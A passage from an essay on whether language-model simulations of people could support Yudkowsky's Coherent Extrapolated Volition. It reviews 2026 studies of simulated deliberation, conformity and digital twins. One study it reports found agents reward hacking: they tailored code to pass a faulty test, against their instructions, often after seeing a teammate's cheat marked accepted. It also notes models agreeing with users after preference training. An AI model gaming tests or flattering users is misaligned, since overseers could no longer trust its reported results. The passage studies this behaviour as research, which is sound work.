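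When asked about values on green energy, the model switched from "yes" to "no" at least half the time only when about 85% of its peers disagreed, while 63% was enough to switch it from "no" to "yes". For attitudes, the pattern was reversed, with 63% needed to switch from "yes" to "no" and 93% to switch from "no" to "yes". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers tested on fewer questions, changed its answer when only 40% to 50% of its peers disagreed. Whether a modelled village keeps its dissenters might therefore depend on which company's model the programmers used.

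The agents in that study saw only a count of answers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could see each other's work. Across 17 experiments, most of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 20,111 agents tried to solve programming problems. One of the tests that checked their code was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade tailoring code to pass that test.

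When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. After a teammate's cheat appeared in the team's shared record with the label "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Vaid then kept the cheat the same but added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated.

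This matters for any filter that works while the model is running. If the AI condemns an influence but leaves it in people's memories, some of them may still follow it. That favours going back to before the influence occurred. Warnings also worked better when given early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% still cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted.

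The agents don't seem to have become lastingly more willing to cheat. When they went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If we used these two models to predict how quickly cheating would spread among people, we would get opposite answers.

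### Simulated discussions

Two other studies from 2026 compared simulated discussions with real ones. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave six language models the profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans and asked them eight policy questions from national surveys. With the main model, GPT-6 Sol, the share choosing each answer differed from the real share by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. The simulated answers matched the real ones on which of two groups favoured a policy more in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

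The researchers then put the agents into groups of six for three rounds of discussion. The exchanges looked good, with agents answering each other respectfully and between 35% and 50% of them changing sides. But Jang and colleagues also ran a remove-and-rerun test that removed the other agents' influence. Each agent went through the same rounds seeing only what it had said itself, and in five of the six models the groups' final positions were nearly the same. On most questions, the agents would have reached much the same result alone, as in Yudkowsky's padded cell.

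The agents also failed to reproduce a real deliberative poll. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Support for resuming was 57% at first, 59.3% after the panel had studied the issue and 59.2% after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents for each model from survey respondents' records. The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89% across the six models, and after discussion most agents in every model favored halting construction. The agents had shorter discussions than the real panel and no experts to question, which may explain some of the difference.

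Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used language-model agents to replay 100 real group discussions of a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Each agent ran on a DeepSeek model and started from the answer one real participant had given before the discussion. In the 45 groups where every human spoke, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% for the agents in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode.

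When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar symbols with neutral words, the reasoning agents still agreed in nearly every group, but in 74% of groups they agreed on a wrong answer, so finding the truth doesn't explain their agreement. On the original puzzle, they agreed in 91% of groups even when they couldn't see each other's messages. In chat mode, by contrast, hiding the messages cut agreement from 87% to 31%, so those agents were influencing each other.

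This is a serious problem for a joint extrapolation, because CEV acts where people's wishes cohere. A hundred villagers played by one language model may agree only because they share its tendencies. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which agents from some model families drift towards a position other than their stated starting opinion and can end up outside the range of opinions the group began with. If they only averaged each other's views, as in DeGroot's model, they would stay within that range.

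### Simulated individuals

Language models predict particular people better when given a lot of information about them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that simulations built from those interviews predicted people's answers to a social survey 86% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again. It also describes a later dataset with more than 500 answers per person. Simulations based on that dataset predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers tested.

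High accuracy can be misleading. If 80% of villagers favour sharing, an AI that guesses "yes" for everyone will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about Ana. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem in predictions of personality, where many models had low average errors because they stayed close to what is typical of people in general. Knowing what is typical isn't enough for a filter, which has to tell whether a particular person responded to a reason or to the preacher's voice.

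### Earlier work with real people and old texts

A 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI system called the Habermas Machine to help real people agree. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the researchers tested it on 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023. Participants wrote their opinions, one language model drafted group statements, and another predicted how strongly people would endorse each draft. Participants then criticized a statement and the system revised it.

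More than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the groups ended up less divided. But a system that searches for words people will endorse may find common ground or just vaguer words. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from the critic Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to be engineered towards consensus.

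Participants still had to read, write and come back for another round. *Habermolt* (2026) treats this as the main limit on such systems and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That saves time and brings the method closer to a joint extrapolation, but it removes the people who could have said the machine had misunderstood them.

Another 2024 project, ProgressGym, trained language models on texts from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first and gave AI systems the task of following and predicting how values changed. Models like these could help test the Last Judge, since one trained only on texts from before 1800 could give a rough idea of what the writers of those texts would have rejected. But they would represent writers much better than people who were illiterate.

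### Why the agents change their answers

Even if simulated villagers changed their minds as often as real ones, they might do it for different reasons. People sometimes conform to avoid disapproval, but when Gemini reads that 75% of its peers disagree, it has no actual peers who could disapprove. If it changes its answer, it may be imitating what people write in such situations, or treating the figure as a hint about which answer the user wants. In a later stage of training, developers train models to produce answers that human evaluators like, and Vaid notes that models tend to agree with users as a result. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a benchmark on which this stage made models behave less like people.

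The reasons can be strange: in one experiment, for example, Jang and colleagues gave agents an argument against their current position and varied who had supposedly made it. When they attributed the argument to the agent's own previous turn, between 81% and 93% of agents switched sides. In five of the six models, agents switched least often when the argument came from a fellow participant. Ana would probably deny it if someone falsely told her that she had argued against sharing ten minutes ago.

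Vaid's agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the team had accepted it, but a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its answer. Vaid therefore gives more weight to the experiments that changed only the label. People's explanations are unreliable too, but an AI studying language models in place of people would have to account for both kinds of error.

A defender of CEV can fairly say that Yudkowsky had a much better model in mind, perhaps one based on a complete readout of each person's brain. Today's failures don't rule out such a model, but they do show that a lifelike discussion is poor evidence of an accurate one. A more convincing test would be to have a model predict the results of several deliberative polls in advance, including which participants would change their minds and what would happen if the organizers left out a speaker.

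### When the model is a person

Simulating Ana's indoctrination accurately enough for these tests might mean indoctrinating someone. Yudkowsky discusses the possibility that an AI can't model people accurately without simulating them in so much detail that the simulations are themselves people.

He hopes to avoid this with rougher predictions. People can imagine how a friend would react without creating a second friend, and a population may be easier to predict than an individual. An AI might predict with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something, without predicting in detail how any of them would reach that decision. But he worries that forbidding sentient simulations could bias the results, especially on moral questions such as which simulations count as sentient. In 2004 he left the problem open and suggested that people ask him again in a year.

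The AI might be able to work out what most people would conclude from rough predictions. Such predictions would help it much less in judging whether an influence was legitimate, because that depends on what happened inside the people it changed. The remove-and-rerun design is the most informative of the three about this, but it would also do the most harm if the villagers were people. To learn whether Ana was persuaded at the meeting or only worn down, the AI would have to keep someone very like her awake for three nights. Trying every combination of 20 influences in a village of 200 would mean simulating about 200 million lives, nearly all of them spent in a famine and many of them under the pressures the AI suspects of being illegitimate.

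Forbidding the worst influences from the start would spare the villagers this, though they would miss some of what they might have learned. The AI could model threats and indoctrination only roughly, and rely for evidence on what has already happened to real people in juries, schools and armies.
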